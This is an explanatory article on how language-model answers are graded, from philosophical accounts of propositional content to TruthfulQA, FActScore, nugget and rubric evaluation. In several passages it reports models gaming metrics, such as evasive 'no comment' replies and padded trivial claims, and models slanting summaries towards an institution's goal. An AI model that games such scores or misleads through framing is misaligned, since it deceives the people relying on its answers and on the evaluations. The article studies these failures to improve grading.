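# Grading model answers by the content they express rather than by truth value alone

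## What is the difference between grading an answer's truth and grading its content?

Researchers test language models largely by asking them questions and marking the replies. One rule for marking is to pass any reply that is true. Another is to pass a reply only if it says the same thing as an answer the examiner already trusts. Both rules reject false replies, since a false reply can't say the same thing as a true answer. Only the first rule passes a reply that is true but isn't the answer.

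Suppose the question is "Where was Marie Curie born?" and the reference answer is "Warsaw". One model replies "Poland", another "a city on the Vistula", and a third "she was born in 1867". All three replies are true, since Warsaw is in Poland, the Vistula runs through it, and Curie was born in 1867. An examiner who checks only for truth would have to pass all of them, along with "the Russian Empire", which ruled Warsaw at the time, and "somewhere in the northern hemisphere".

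The *truth value* of a statement is whether it is true or false. Its *content* is what it says, as opposed to its wording and its truth value. Philosophers call this content a proposition. When a German speaker says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker says "Snow is white", the proposition is what both have said, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997). The *reference answer* is the trusted answer, here "Warsaw", and the *candidate answer* is the model's answer. The *grader* is whatever decides whether the candidate counts as correct, and it may be a rule, a program, another model or a person.

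A statement A *entails* a statement B when B must be true if A is true. "She was born in Warsaw in 1867" entails "She was born in Warsaw", but not the other way round. "Poland" is a weakened form of the reference. Warsaw is in Poland, so being born in Warsaw entails being born in Poland, but someone born in Poland may come from Kraków. Her birth year and birth city entail nothing about each other.

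A grader makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a candidate that does not express the required content, and a *false rejection* when it fails one that does. *Precision* is the share of passed candidates that express the required content, so false acceptances lower it. *Recall* is the share of candidates with the required content that the grader passes, so false rejections lower it. For example, suppose a grader receives five candidates for the Curie question, "Warsaw", "Warszawa" (the city's Polish name), "Poland", "a city on the Vistula" and "she was born in 1867". Only the first two have the required content. A truth-only grader passes all five, for a precision of 2/5 and a recall of 2/2. A grader that requires an exact copy of the reference passes only "Warsaw", for a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/2. If the reference is true, any candidate with the same content is also true, so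 a grader that judges truth correctly never makes a false rejection, and its only errors are false acceptances.

### Five standards of sameness

Content grading needs a test for when two answers say the same thing. Philosophers and logicians have proposed several, which the table lists from loosest to strictest. Each pair of statements meets the standard in its own row but fails the one in the row below. The ice-cream pair comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021).

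| Standard | A pair that meets it | Why the pair fails the next standard |
|---|---|---|
| Same truth value | "Curie was born in Warsaw" / "Curie was born in 1867" | She could have been born in Warsaw in 1866 |
| True in the same possible situations | "5 is prime" / "The square root of 2 is irrational" | Getting from one to the other takes arithmetic as well as logic |
| Equivalent by logic alone | "Mary is eating an ice cream" / "Mary is eating an ice cream, and John is either eating chips or not" | Only one of them is about John |
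| Same structure or subject matter | "Snow is white" / "Schnee ist weiss" | The letters differ |
| Same string | "Warsaw" / "Warsaw" | There is no stricter standard |

In 1892, the German logician Gottlob Frege argued for distinguishing a sentence's truth value from its content. "The morning star is a body illuminated by the sun" and "The evening star is a body illuminated by the sun" are both true, and both are about Venus. But a person who did not know that the morning star is the evening star could accept one and deny the other. Frege concluded that the sentences express different thoughts.

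Possible situations offer one way to explain the difference. If "the morning star" means whatever bright body appears before sunrise, we can describe a situation in which that body is a distant sun with its own light, while Venus still appears in the evening. In that situation, the sentence about the morning star is false and the sentence about the evening star is true. This explanation fails if the expressions are proper names. Saul Kripke argued in the early 1970s that a name refers to the same individual in every possible situation we use it to describe. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", the old names for the evening and the morning star, would then both refer to Venus in all of these situations, and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be true in every one, as "Hesperus is Hesperus" is. Explaining Frege's puzzle would then require a finer distinction in content than possible situations provide.

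Matching strings is strict, but it is safe only while the question stays fixed. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, give the example of a host who asks which of John, Bill and Mary will come to a party. The reply "John and Mary" means that those two will come. If the host asks which of the three will *not* come, the same reply means that John and Mary will stay away. A short answer has a definite content only together with its question, so a grader has to read the two together before comparing the answer with anything.

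### The trouble with necessary truths

Philosophers call a complete way things could have been a *possible world*. On the possible-worlds account of content, which grew out of the logic of the late 1950s and 1960s, a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. The account works well for ordinary facts. Learning that Curie was born in Warsaw rules out every world in which she was born elsewhere. Learning that she was born in Poland rules out fewer worlds, and learning that she was born in 1867 rules out different ones, so the three statements correspond to three different sets.

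A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so it rules out none of them. The account therefore gives every mathematical truth the same content, the set of all worlds. "5 is prime" has the same content as "The square root of 2 is irrational", Fermat's Last Theorem, and even "If Rome is in Italy, then Rome is in Italy". It is just as awkward that adding a necessary truth to any statement leaves its content unchanged, and that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structured propositions points out, anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that there is no greatest natural number.

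A grader that applied this standard to mathematics would be no better than the truth-only grader, because every true answer would match every true reference. Logical equivalence has the same problem once the usual axioms are assumed, because any two proved theorems are then equivalent.

Distinctions between contents that are true in all the same worlds are called *hyperintensional*, a term the logician Max Cresswell introduced in 1975. One way to draw them is to treat propositions as having parts. On this structured account, "Jason loves Patty" expresses a complex made up of Jason, the relation of loving, and Patty, arranged according to the sentence's grammar. "5 is prime" expresses a proposition that contains the number 5 and the property of being prime. The proposition expressed by "The square root of 2 is irrational" contains neither, so a grader can distinguish the two sentences by their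 content.

The structured account has trouble with synonyms, though. "Whistle-pig" is another word for a woodchuck. If the parts of a proposition are the things themselves, as one version of the account holds, then "A woodchuck is a whistle-pig" and "A woodchuck is a woodchuck" have the same parts in the same order, and so the same content. Somebody who asks what a whistle-pig is will want a grader that can tell these answers apart. The account can also be too strict. "It's windy and rainy" and "It's rainy and windy" differ in order, but hardly anyone would say they give different information about the weather. If every change in a sentence produced a new proposition, there would be little point in having propositions, since they were meant to be what different sentences can share.

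A different approach keeps the sets of worlds and adds what a statement is *about*. In his book *Aboutness* (2014), Stephen Yablo treats a subject matter as a way of dividing up the worlds. The subject "how many stars there are" groups together worlds that contain equally many stars. The full content of a statement is then its set of worlds along with its subject matter. This method separates the ice-cream sentences in the table, since only one of them mentions John and his chips. But it can't separate some pairs of impossible statements. "Hobbes squared the circle" and "Daniel Nolan squared the circle" concern different people, but neither is true in any possible world, so no way of grouping worlds can tell them apart. Later theorists, including Franz Berto, solve this problem by assigning each statement a topic directly, as a second component alongside its set of worlds. However, as Igor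 Douven complained in 2025, this leaves open when two simple sentences share a topic, which a grader needs to know to judge reworded answers.

Standards for sameness of content may not fall on a single scale from coarse to fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hyperintensionality illustrates this with Lois Lane, who does not know that Superman is Clark Kent. She knows that Clark Kent is in New York but not that Superman is, so the two statements differ when we report what she *knows*. They do not differ when we explain *why* he is there: if Clark Kent is in New York because he loves the Guggenheim Museum, so is Superman. The reverse holds for "Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim" and "'Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim' is true". Lois knows one if she knows the other, but the two differ in explanations, since the sentence is true because he loves the museum, while he does not love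 the museum because he loves the museum. "Knows" and "because" therefore each separate a pair that the other does not. The order of the table's rows is useful but not strict, and the row for structure and subject matter covers several standards that draw different distinctions.

One objection to contents this fine-grained concerns negation. Suppose C and D are different propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds. The negation of C is the proposition that is true just when C is false, and likewise for D. Those conditions hold in the same worlds, so if each condition picks out only one proposition, C and D have the same negation. Negating that shared negation gives back both C and D, so they are the same proposition after all. Cresswell himself came to think that this argument defeats the central claim of the structured account. Anyone who resists it must hold that several propositions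 can share one truth condition, and then needs a new account of what "not" means.

Robert Stalnaker defends the coarse view by explaining apparent ignorance of a necessary truth as ignorance of what a sentence expresses. In *Assertion Revisited*, he imagines a man called O'Leary who thinks that Hesperus might not be Phosphorus, and asks what O'Leary thinks the world might be like. Presumably O'Leary has in mind a world where one heavenly body appears in the evening and is called "Hesperus", while a different one appears in the morning and is called "Phosphorus". Such worlds are possible, and the statement "Hesperus is Phosphorus" rules them out for him. On this view, O'Leary lacks contingent information about which proposition the sentence expresses. Stalnaker treats mathematics the same way: a person who doubts a theorem has failed to see that a complicated sentence expresses the set of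 all worlds.

The extension is hard to believe. A mathematician who wonders whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes knows what "even", "sum" and "prime" mean and can parse the sentence. Her doubt seems to be about numbers rather than language.

The dispute continues, and the philosophers Kit Fine and Timothy Williamson took opposite sides in a debate in Oxford in March 2026. Fine (2026), in *Hyperintensionality*, argued that even if the world contains no distinctions finer than possible worlds, language may connect with it in finer ways. Only one fact could make "Johnny is having ice cream" true, but two could make "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" true, although the sentences are logically equivalent. The difference matters when a parent gives permission, because a child who is told he may have ice cream can't conclude that he may have ice cream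 and chocolate. Williamson replied that possible worlds are simple, well understood and known to be consistent, whereas very fine-grained propositions run into a relative of Russell's paradox. He also thinks that the examples that make fine-grained contents attractive rest on unreliable judgement. "Furze" and "gorse", for example, are two words for one plant. If asked why furze is as prickly as gorse, we accept "because furze is gorse" and reject "because furze is furze", though Williamson holds that the words are synonyms and the two explanations mean the same.

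This dispute about propositions matters less for grading than one might expect, because on either view, a grader needs to check more than whether a mathematical answer is true in the same possible worlds as the correct one. Williamson agrees that "furze is furze" doesn't help the person who asked and calls it "a lousy answer", and a grader should catch lousy answers. If Williamson and Stalnaker are right, the grader should also compare something other than propositions, such as the sentences or the information a reader can get from them. If Fine is right, it can compare propositions.

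### Sameness relative to a question

With ordinary facts, the risk is often a standard that is too strict. "She was born in Warsaw in 1867" and "She was born at 16 Freta Street, Warsaw" are true in different possible situations, so the only standard in the table they meet is sameness of truth value. But an examiner with "Warsaw" in the answer key should accept both.

The theory of questions explains why. Charles Hamblin proposed in 1958 that answers are statements, that the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility, and that knowing what a question means is knowing what counts as an answer to it. Groenendijk and Stokhof, in *Questions*, derive from these principles that a question divides the possible worlds into cells. Each cell is one complete answer, and exactly one cell contains the actual world. If "Where was Marie Curie born?" asks for a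 city, one cell contains all the worlds where she was born in Warsaw, another contains all the worlds where she was born in Kraków, and so on.

The 1990 lecture notes by Groenendijk and Stokhof turn this picture into definitions. A proposition *is* a complete answer if it coincides with a cell. It *gives* a complete answer if it is not contradictory and lies wholly inside a cell. It is a *partial* answer if it consists of some of the cells joined together, but not all of them. The candidates now fall into place:

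- "Warsaw" is a complete answer.
- "16 Freta Street, Warsaw" and "Warsaw, in 1867" each give a complete answer and add something that nobody asked for.
- "Poland" is a partial answer. If we hold the map fixed, it joins the cells for Warsaw, Kraków, Gdańsk and the other Polish cities. "A city on the Vistula" joins a smaller group, which still includes Kraków.
- "She was born in 1867" is no answer at all, even a partial one. She could have been born in 1867 in any city, so the statement overlaps every cell and excludes none.

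The same definitions yield a test of sameness. For a proposition P and a question Q, take all the cells of Q that overlap with P and join them. The result is the answer that P gives to Q:

answer(P, Q) = ⋃ { C ∈ Q : C ∩ P ≠ ∅ }

Two candidate answers settle the question in the same way when this formula returns the same set for both. The street address and the year-stamped reply are different statements, but each overlaps only the Warsaw cell, so they settle the question in the same way.

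The reply "She was born in Warsaw in 1876" is false because the year is wrong, but it still lies inside the Warsaw cell, and the answer it gives to the question is true. Groenendijk and Stokhof point out this possibility in general terms. A truth-only grader fails the reply, while a purely question-relative grader passes it. An examiner who wants to penalise the wrong year has to check the truth of the whole reply as well as the answer it gives.

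Whether an answer settles a question also depends on what the questioner already knows. To somebody who knows that Curie was born in either Warsaw or Paris, "Poland" is a complete answer. Even "she was born in 1867" would be enough for a biographer who knew where Curie's mother lived each year but not when Curie was born. Groenendijk and Stokhof account for this by dividing up only the possible worlds compatible with the questioner's information. A written test usually doesn't specify what the questioner knows. Its writer has in effect assumed a questioner who hasn't ruled out any city, which is why "Poland" fails.

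The picture has limits that matter to graders. Some questions have several complete and equally good answers. The standard example is "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", which can be answered by naming any one shop, without ruling out the others. A grader whose answer key lists only one shop will wrongly reject the rest. Theorists also disagree about what an answer is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* discusses the reply "Someone over three inches tall" to the question "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" Most theorists say that this is not an answer, but David Braun (2006) counts it as a correct one. By that lenient notion, "a city on the Vistula" would presumably be correct too. *Questions* concludes that ordinary usage fixes no single notion of an answer, so theorists have to specify which one they mean. Examiners also have to specify which notion they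 are using.

The method's most serious limit is in mathematics. "Is 5 prime?" does not divide the possible worlds, because the "yes" cell contains all of them, leaving none for "no". Every consistent statement lies inside that one cell, so by the definition, "snow is white" is a complete answer to "Is 5 prime?". The method that sorts the replies about Curie so well therefore cannot sort replies about a theorem.

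### Choosing a standard and building a grader

The right standard therefore depends on what is being graded. For a question about a birthplace, a grader should check whether the candidate picks out the same cell as the reference, meaning the same birthplace. For a translation, it should also check subject matter, since an addition about John and his chips would be an error even though it adds nothing logically. For a spelling test, it should compare strings. For a database query, comparing current results is not enough, because two queries can return the same rows today and different rows after the next update. For a formal theorem, the grader has to check structure or subject matter, since looser standards accept every true statement.

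Grading by truth alone is enough when a test forces a model to choose among complete answers to a question. Complete answers exclude one another, so only one can be true, and the true choice is the right one. For example, truth is enough to grade "Was Curie born in Warsaw, yes or no?" or a question that asks for her birthplace and lists four cities. It is not enough if the list includes both "Warsaw" and "Poland", because both are true.

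*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) draws on three years of maintaining a widely used software library for testing language models. The paper presents one difficulty, the "Key Problem", as shaping the whole field. A model can express one idea in many wordings, so a grader ideally needs an automatic way to tell when two sentences have the same content. The best automatic tools for this are language models, which are themselves being tested. The paper describes the problem mainly as false rejection, where the grader rejects a right answer because of its wording. The replies about Curie show the opposite error, and a grader that accepts more varied wording to avoid false rejections may make that error more often.

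Biderman and colleagues sort the usual responses into three groups. The most common response is to restrict the form of the answer until a machine can check it. Multiple choice does this, and it works because the options are normally complete answers that exclude one another. Test builders can also force the model to write in a set format, or search its reply for the reference string. Occasionally a program can check correctness directly, as when a test suite runs the model's code. But multiple choice no longer shows what the model would have said without the options. A model that would have replied "Poland" to the open question may well choose "Warsaw" from a list.

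Another response is to have software estimate how close the candidate is to the reference. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short runs of words that two texts share. They take little compute and are, in principle, exactly repeatable, but their scores can be misleading. If the reference is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the wrong answer "Marie Curie was born in Kraków" shares five of its six words, while the correct answer "Warszawa" shares none. More recent graders are large language models, which can mark "Warszawa" as correct but which, as Biderman and colleagues note, have well-documented flaws.

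The remaining option is to pay people to judge the answers. Experts can in principle decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but careful human studies are slow and expensive, and annotators have biases too, especially when judging complex matters such as factual correctness. Training the annotators reduces these errors but makes the work even harder to scale. Biderman and colleagues do not think any of these methods solves the Key Problem in general. They hold that an evaluator can only look for the best method for a particular evaluation.

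## What do truthfulness scores miss in long or evasive answers?

If a model is asked where Marie Curie was born and answers "Warsaw", a grader can compare that one statement with the reference answer. A biography of Curie contains dozens of statements, and a refusal to answer contains none. A grader that looks only for falsehoods can give full marks to the refusal, and also to a biography that tells the reader nothing useful.

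### TruthfulQA and "I have no comment"

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?", that some people answer falsely because of a popular misconception. It counts an answer as truthful if and only if the answer avoids asserting a false statement. "I have no comment" is truthful because it asserts nothing about mirrors, and the tautology "You smash a mirror" is truthful too. The paper points out that a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful.

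Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness separately. An evaluator gave each answer one label for truth and another for informativeness, and each label had a fixed score from 0 to 1. "I have no comment" gets 1.0 for truth but only 0.1 for informativeness if the question has an answer. The tautology gets 1.0 for truth and 0.0 for informativeness.

The most truthful model did much worse on the second score. It was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 20% under the standard prompt. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, so nearly all of the gain came from uninformative answers. The much smaller 60-million-parameter version of UnifiedQA was also truthful on 58% of the questions, but only 8% of its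 answers were both true and informative. A human participant scored 94% for truth and 87% for answers that were both true and informative.

Even together, the two scores do not measure whether an answer has the right content, because an answer counts as informative if it is potentially relevant. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who won the 2024 presidential election. The answer, that Donald Trump won in 2016, is true but about a different election, and it gets half marks for informativeness.

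TruthfulQA's results for GPT-3 are out of date, and much of its original format has fallen out of use. Many evaluators used its multiple-choice version, which is easier to mark. In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja showed that a small classifier could do very well on that version without seeing the questions, for example by picking the odd one out. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer per question, and current models come close to the human score on it. Models cannot evade a question in this format, but they may still be able to choose the correct answer without reading the question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing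 would give 50%. Negations helped most, which is partly to be expected, since the right reply to a misconception is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the classifier does little better than chance.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

None of these versions tests long answers. The usual method for those is to split the answer into small claims and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the procedure using biographies:

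1. Ask the model for a biography of a named person.
2. Split the text into atomic claims, short sentences that each carry one piece of information.
3. Check each claim against a chosen source, in this case English Wikipedia.
4. Report the share of claims that the source supports.

The score for one answer is therefore

score = supported claims / all claims

and the model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. Refusals drop out of the average, so declining earns no credit directly, as it did in TruthfulQA. It can still help a model that declines the hard cases. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, declined 14% of the prompts, and Min and colleagues presume that this improved its score.

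Human annotators gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3%, the earlier OpenAI model InstructGPT 42.5%, and the search-based system PerplexityAI 71.5%. When two annotators labelled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system. All three systems made more errors about obscure people than about famous ones, and more towards the end of a biography than at the beginning. An automated version, in which a language model checks claims against retrieved passages, came within 2 percentage points of the human scores.

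However, the formula gives every claim the same weight. Suppose a model writes this biography:

> Marie Curie was a human being. She had a mother. She had a father. She was once a child. She lived on Earth. She breathed air. She ate food. She slept. She had a name. She has died.

All ten claims are true, and a grader that accepts obvious inferences from an encyclopedia article will mark them all as supported, so the biography scores 100%. A biography with nine facts about Curie's discoveries and one wrong date scores 90%. Min and colleagues' annotators could lower a score by marking a claim as irrelevant, but only if it was clearly unrelated to the prompt. "She had a mother" would not qualify as irrelevant because it is about Curie.

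Min and colleagues state that their score measures precision and not recall, and others have shown that it is easy to exploit. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They also found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text could score over 80%. To prevent this, they filter the claims after the answer is split up and before the claims are checked. The filter weights each claim by how improbable it is given a list of claims that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person breathes". It then selects claims so that none entails another and their total weight is as large as possible.

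This filter would remove most of the ten sentences about Curie, but it does not require any particular content, so a biography made up of ten obscure facts about her cycling holidays would pass.

### Counting the true claims

A natural repair is to add a measure of recall. The difficulty, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, is that nobody can usually list every claim that an ideal long answer should include. Wei and colleagues (2024) got round this by choosing a number K, the number of supported claims that a reader wants. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

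precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with F1@K set to 0 if S is 0. The last formula is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. For answers with no more than K supported claims, it simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K).

Here are three biographies of Curie, scored with K = 20:

| Biography | S | N | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
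|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten trivial sentences | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Ten true claims about her scientific work | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Nine true claims about her work and one wrong date | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The first two biographies share no claims but get the same score, because the formula uses only S, N and K. Replacing one true claim with another doesn't change the result, so this "recall" measures how many true claims appear, not which ones. F1@K penalises very short answers, including the ten sentences above, but the model can avoid the penalty by adding ten more of the same kind.

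The choice of K is a further weakness. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports that Wei and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produced. Jafari and colleagues object that the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and the level of detail requested, and cannot be inferred from what models write.

This problem is easy to fix when there is a list of the claims an answer should contain. *Precise Information Control* covers tasks where the prompt supplies such a list, and it measures recall as the share of listed claims that appear in the answer. An answer that contains none of them, such as ten sentences about breathing and sleeping, scores zero. Two answers can still tie by covering different halves of the list.

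### Scoring against a list of required points

Graders used such lists for long answers well before large language models. In 2003, Ellen Voorhees introduced the "nugget" method at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes a nugget as a fact that an assessor can mark as present in or absent from an answer. To make the answer key, assessors draw nuggets from documents they judge relevant and label each one "vital" if a good answer must include it, or "okay" if not. Some newer lists also include points to avoid, and an answer loses marks for making them.

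For Curie, the vital nuggets might be that she was born in Warsaw, that she discovered polonium and radium with her husband, and that she won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. To mark a biography, the grader decides whether it expresses each nugget, which is the same decision a grader makes once for a short answer.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a large evaluation of this kind. The systems searched a fixed collection of documents and wrote answers of up to 400 words to requests several sentences long. One request asked about the impact of sports on society, and a vital nugget for it was "Athlete compensation is highly unequal and controversial". The main score was the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supported, with no credit for partial support.

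For 22 of the requests, NIST assessors corrected a machine-written list of nuggets and then marked answers by hand. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marked answers against the same corrected lists. It gave all twenty systems that were scored both ways a higher score than the assessors did, with an average of 0.34 against their 0.25. The assessors' top system got 0.39 from them and 0.48 from GPT-4.1. Upadhyay and colleagues found that the two methods ranked the systems in a similar order, and that agreement was weaker when models also wrote the nuggets. A model grader therefore seems good enough for comparing systems. If the assessors are right, though, its absolute scores are too high, because it credits answers with points that people could not find in them.

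Medicine uses similar lists, called rubrics. The most widely used come from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark whose criteria were written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied such rubrics to 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows for medical searches. Of the 41,180 criteria, 28,962 described content to include and 12,218 content to avoid. A typical summary had 12 criteria, and GPT-4.1 checked each one in a separate request.

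Physicians do not always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzed disagreements by physician and criterion, which left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared groups of 90 and 45 physicians and found substantial but uneven agreement. The difficult cases often involved plausible answers that only implied something, such as a restriction on a medication or when to seek emergency care, and the physicians had to decide whether implying it was enough.

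A list of required points can also miss falsehoods, which is the opposite weakness to FActScore's. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took model answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, had a second model insert a single error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. Twelve reviewers with clinical training checked 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two versions often received the same score. In one case, the corrupted answer recommended a hundred times the correct dose. Rubrics did best when a criterion named the specific fact at issue, which requires the rubric's author to have anticipated the error. Checking claims against retrieved sources caught some errors the rubrics missed, but it also flagged some of the original answers.

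It makes sense to measure both how much an answer covers and how much of it is supported. Jafari and colleagues extract a list of facts from retrieved documents and have a model rate each fact for relevance and importance. They then report the share of the listed facts that an answer covers and the share of the answer's claims that the documents support. On 200 general-knowledge prompts, GPT-4o mini covered 42.6% of the facts, and the documents supported 38.6% of its claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite covered slightly more of the facts, 44.4%, but made far more claims, and the documents supported only 28.6% of them. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, since the documents didn't mention most of them and contradicted few.

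### True sentences that mislead

Leaving out a fact can make an answer dangerous as well as less useful. Suppose a pregnant woman asks about isotretinoin, an acne drug, and a model replies, "Isotretinoin is an effective treatment for severe acne. Doctors have prescribed it since the 1980s." Both sentences are true, so the answer scores 100% for precision. But it omits that the drug causes severe birth defects, and the woman may take it if she trusts the answer.

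*RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can mislead without stating a falsehood. The model can omit relevant information, or include it but distort it through framing and emphasis.

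A list of required points catches omissions well if its author anticipated them. For example, the answer about isotretinoin would fail a rubric that requires the pregnancy warning. Omissions are also often simple to fix. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, found that adding the missing background or conditions was often enough to prevent the wrong inference.

Framing is harder to catch. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) presents 160 scenarios in which an institution advises someone on a decision, each with three facts in favour and three against. Models summarised the six facts, first neutrally and then on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to buy a financial product. Across 12 model configurations, the summaries written for the institution still contained about 99% of both the favourable and the unfavourable facts.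 A grader checking for the six facts would have given them nearly full marks. But favourable facts moved ahead of unfavourable ones in all 12 configurations, significantly in 11, and the wording shifted towards the institution's goal in all 12. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

This shows that checking for the presence of each fact is not enough. It is not evidence that models rarely omit things, because six short facts are easy to fit into a summary. A model summarizing a hundred pages has many more opportunities to leave out the awkward ones.

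True statements can also mislead through their order alone. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) rearranged true statements about events so that together they conveyed a false story. FActScore scored 50.45% at distinguishing these stories from faithful accounts, where guessing would score 50%. This is expected, because FActScore checks each claim separately and the falsehood lies in the relation between claims. A method that also checked the order of events scored 65.25%.

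### Good answers that the list's author did not foresee

The main objection to required points is that answers earn credit for matching what the rubric's writer had in mind. A physician might raise a relevant possibility that the rubric omits and get no credit for it. Worse, a rubric might require a step that belongs to only one of several good approaches.

The problem may be large. In another 2025 TREC evaluation, systems wrote reports and assessors compared 24,399 sentences with the nuggets. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), only 9,485 of them, or 39%, mentioned any nugget. The other 61% received no credit for coverage. Some of those sentences were presumably introductions, repetition or padding, so 61% is an upper limit on how much good material the lists missed.

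One reply is that a list need not penalise extra content. Nugget recall deducts nothing for points that aren't on the list, so an answer with all the vital nuggets and an unexpected insight still gets full marks. This works only if a good answer must contain every nugget marked vital. When a question has several acceptable answers, as with the shops that sell Italian newspapers, the list has to accept any of them. The RAGTIME track's automatic grader gave full credit for a nugget if the report contained any one of its listed answers.

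Newer rubrics are written to enforce the same principle. *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write an answer that satisfies the current rubric, then has a reviewer list what the answer is missing. A missing point becomes a new criterion only if any answer would be incomplete without it, whichever valid route the answer took. Steps that matter only to that particular answer's reasoning are left out.

*RubricCraft* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric by comparing varied attempts at the same task. In its main example, three attempts at a spreadsheet task all put the right totals in a new column, but one used a live formula and another pasted in a fixed value. These two attempts got the same score because no criterion in the rubric covered the difference. Comparing them reveals the omission, and the program then repairs the rubric and retests it.

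These methods improve a list by drawing on more documents or more attempts, but they cannot add a good point that appears in none of them. An unusually original answer is the most likely to contain such a point. Crediting it requires a person or model to read what the answer says beyond the list and judge whether it helps the person who asked.

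## How do graders decide whether two short answers say the same thing?

The simplest graders of short answers compare letters or words. Others compare the information in each answer, or what follows from it. The newest use a language model that is given written instructions for making the comparison.

### Comparing strings and words

*Exact match* passes an answer only if it is identical to one of the reference answers, usually ignoring punctuation and small words such as "the". If the only reference answer for Marie Curie's birthplace is "Warsaw", it wrongly rejects "Warszawa". Adding more reference answers helps, but nobody can list every acceptable wording.

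*Token F1* gives credit for shared words. If S words appear in both answers, then

F1 = 2 × S / (words in candidate + words in reference)

and with several references the candidate gets its best score. Against "Warsaw", the reply "16 Freta Street, Warsaw" scores 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.4, and "Warszawa" scores 0. The results are stranger if the reference is a full sentence, "She was born in Warsaw". "Warsaw" then scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 5) = 0.33, while "She was born in 1867" scores 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8. The true-but-different answer beats the right one easily.

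Changing one word can also reverse an answer's meaning while lowering its score only a little. "The drug lowers blood pressure" scores 0.8 against "The drug raises blood pressure". *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives real cases from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. One question asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides many sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain", and the candidate "rain" scores 0.67. Another asks how two classes of computational problems, NP and co-NP, are thought to be related. "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 against the reference, "NP is not equal to co-NP". Both statements are widely believed, but only the reference mentions co-NP. In contrast, "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against "50–140 cm", although the two ranges are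 the same.

Bulian and colleagues found that people accepted a sizeable share of the answers in every band of scores above zero, so a score of 0.6 does not mean an answer is twice as good as one that scores 0.3.

### Answers as good as the reference

Bulian and colleagues replaced word counting with a definition, which they call *answer equivalence*. Given the question and the passage it refers to, a candidate can stand in for the reference if

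1. it contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains, and
2. it adds nothing misleading and no excessive padding.

Despite its name, the relation is asymmetric, because a candidate answer may improve on the reference. For a question asking which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" in place of the reference, "HIV/AIDS". If the two answers were swapped, the shorter one would presumably fail because it leaves out a cause. Similarly, "16 Freta Street, Warsaw" can replace "Warsaw", but not the reverse. If the reference is "Warsaw", "Poland" fails because it omits the city, while "Warsaw, in 1867" should pass unless a rater thinks the year is too much padding.

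Whether two short answers say the same thing can depend on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks what types of teachers are retiring, but not if it asks who is retiring. It can also depend on the date. Bulian and colleagues point out that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022.

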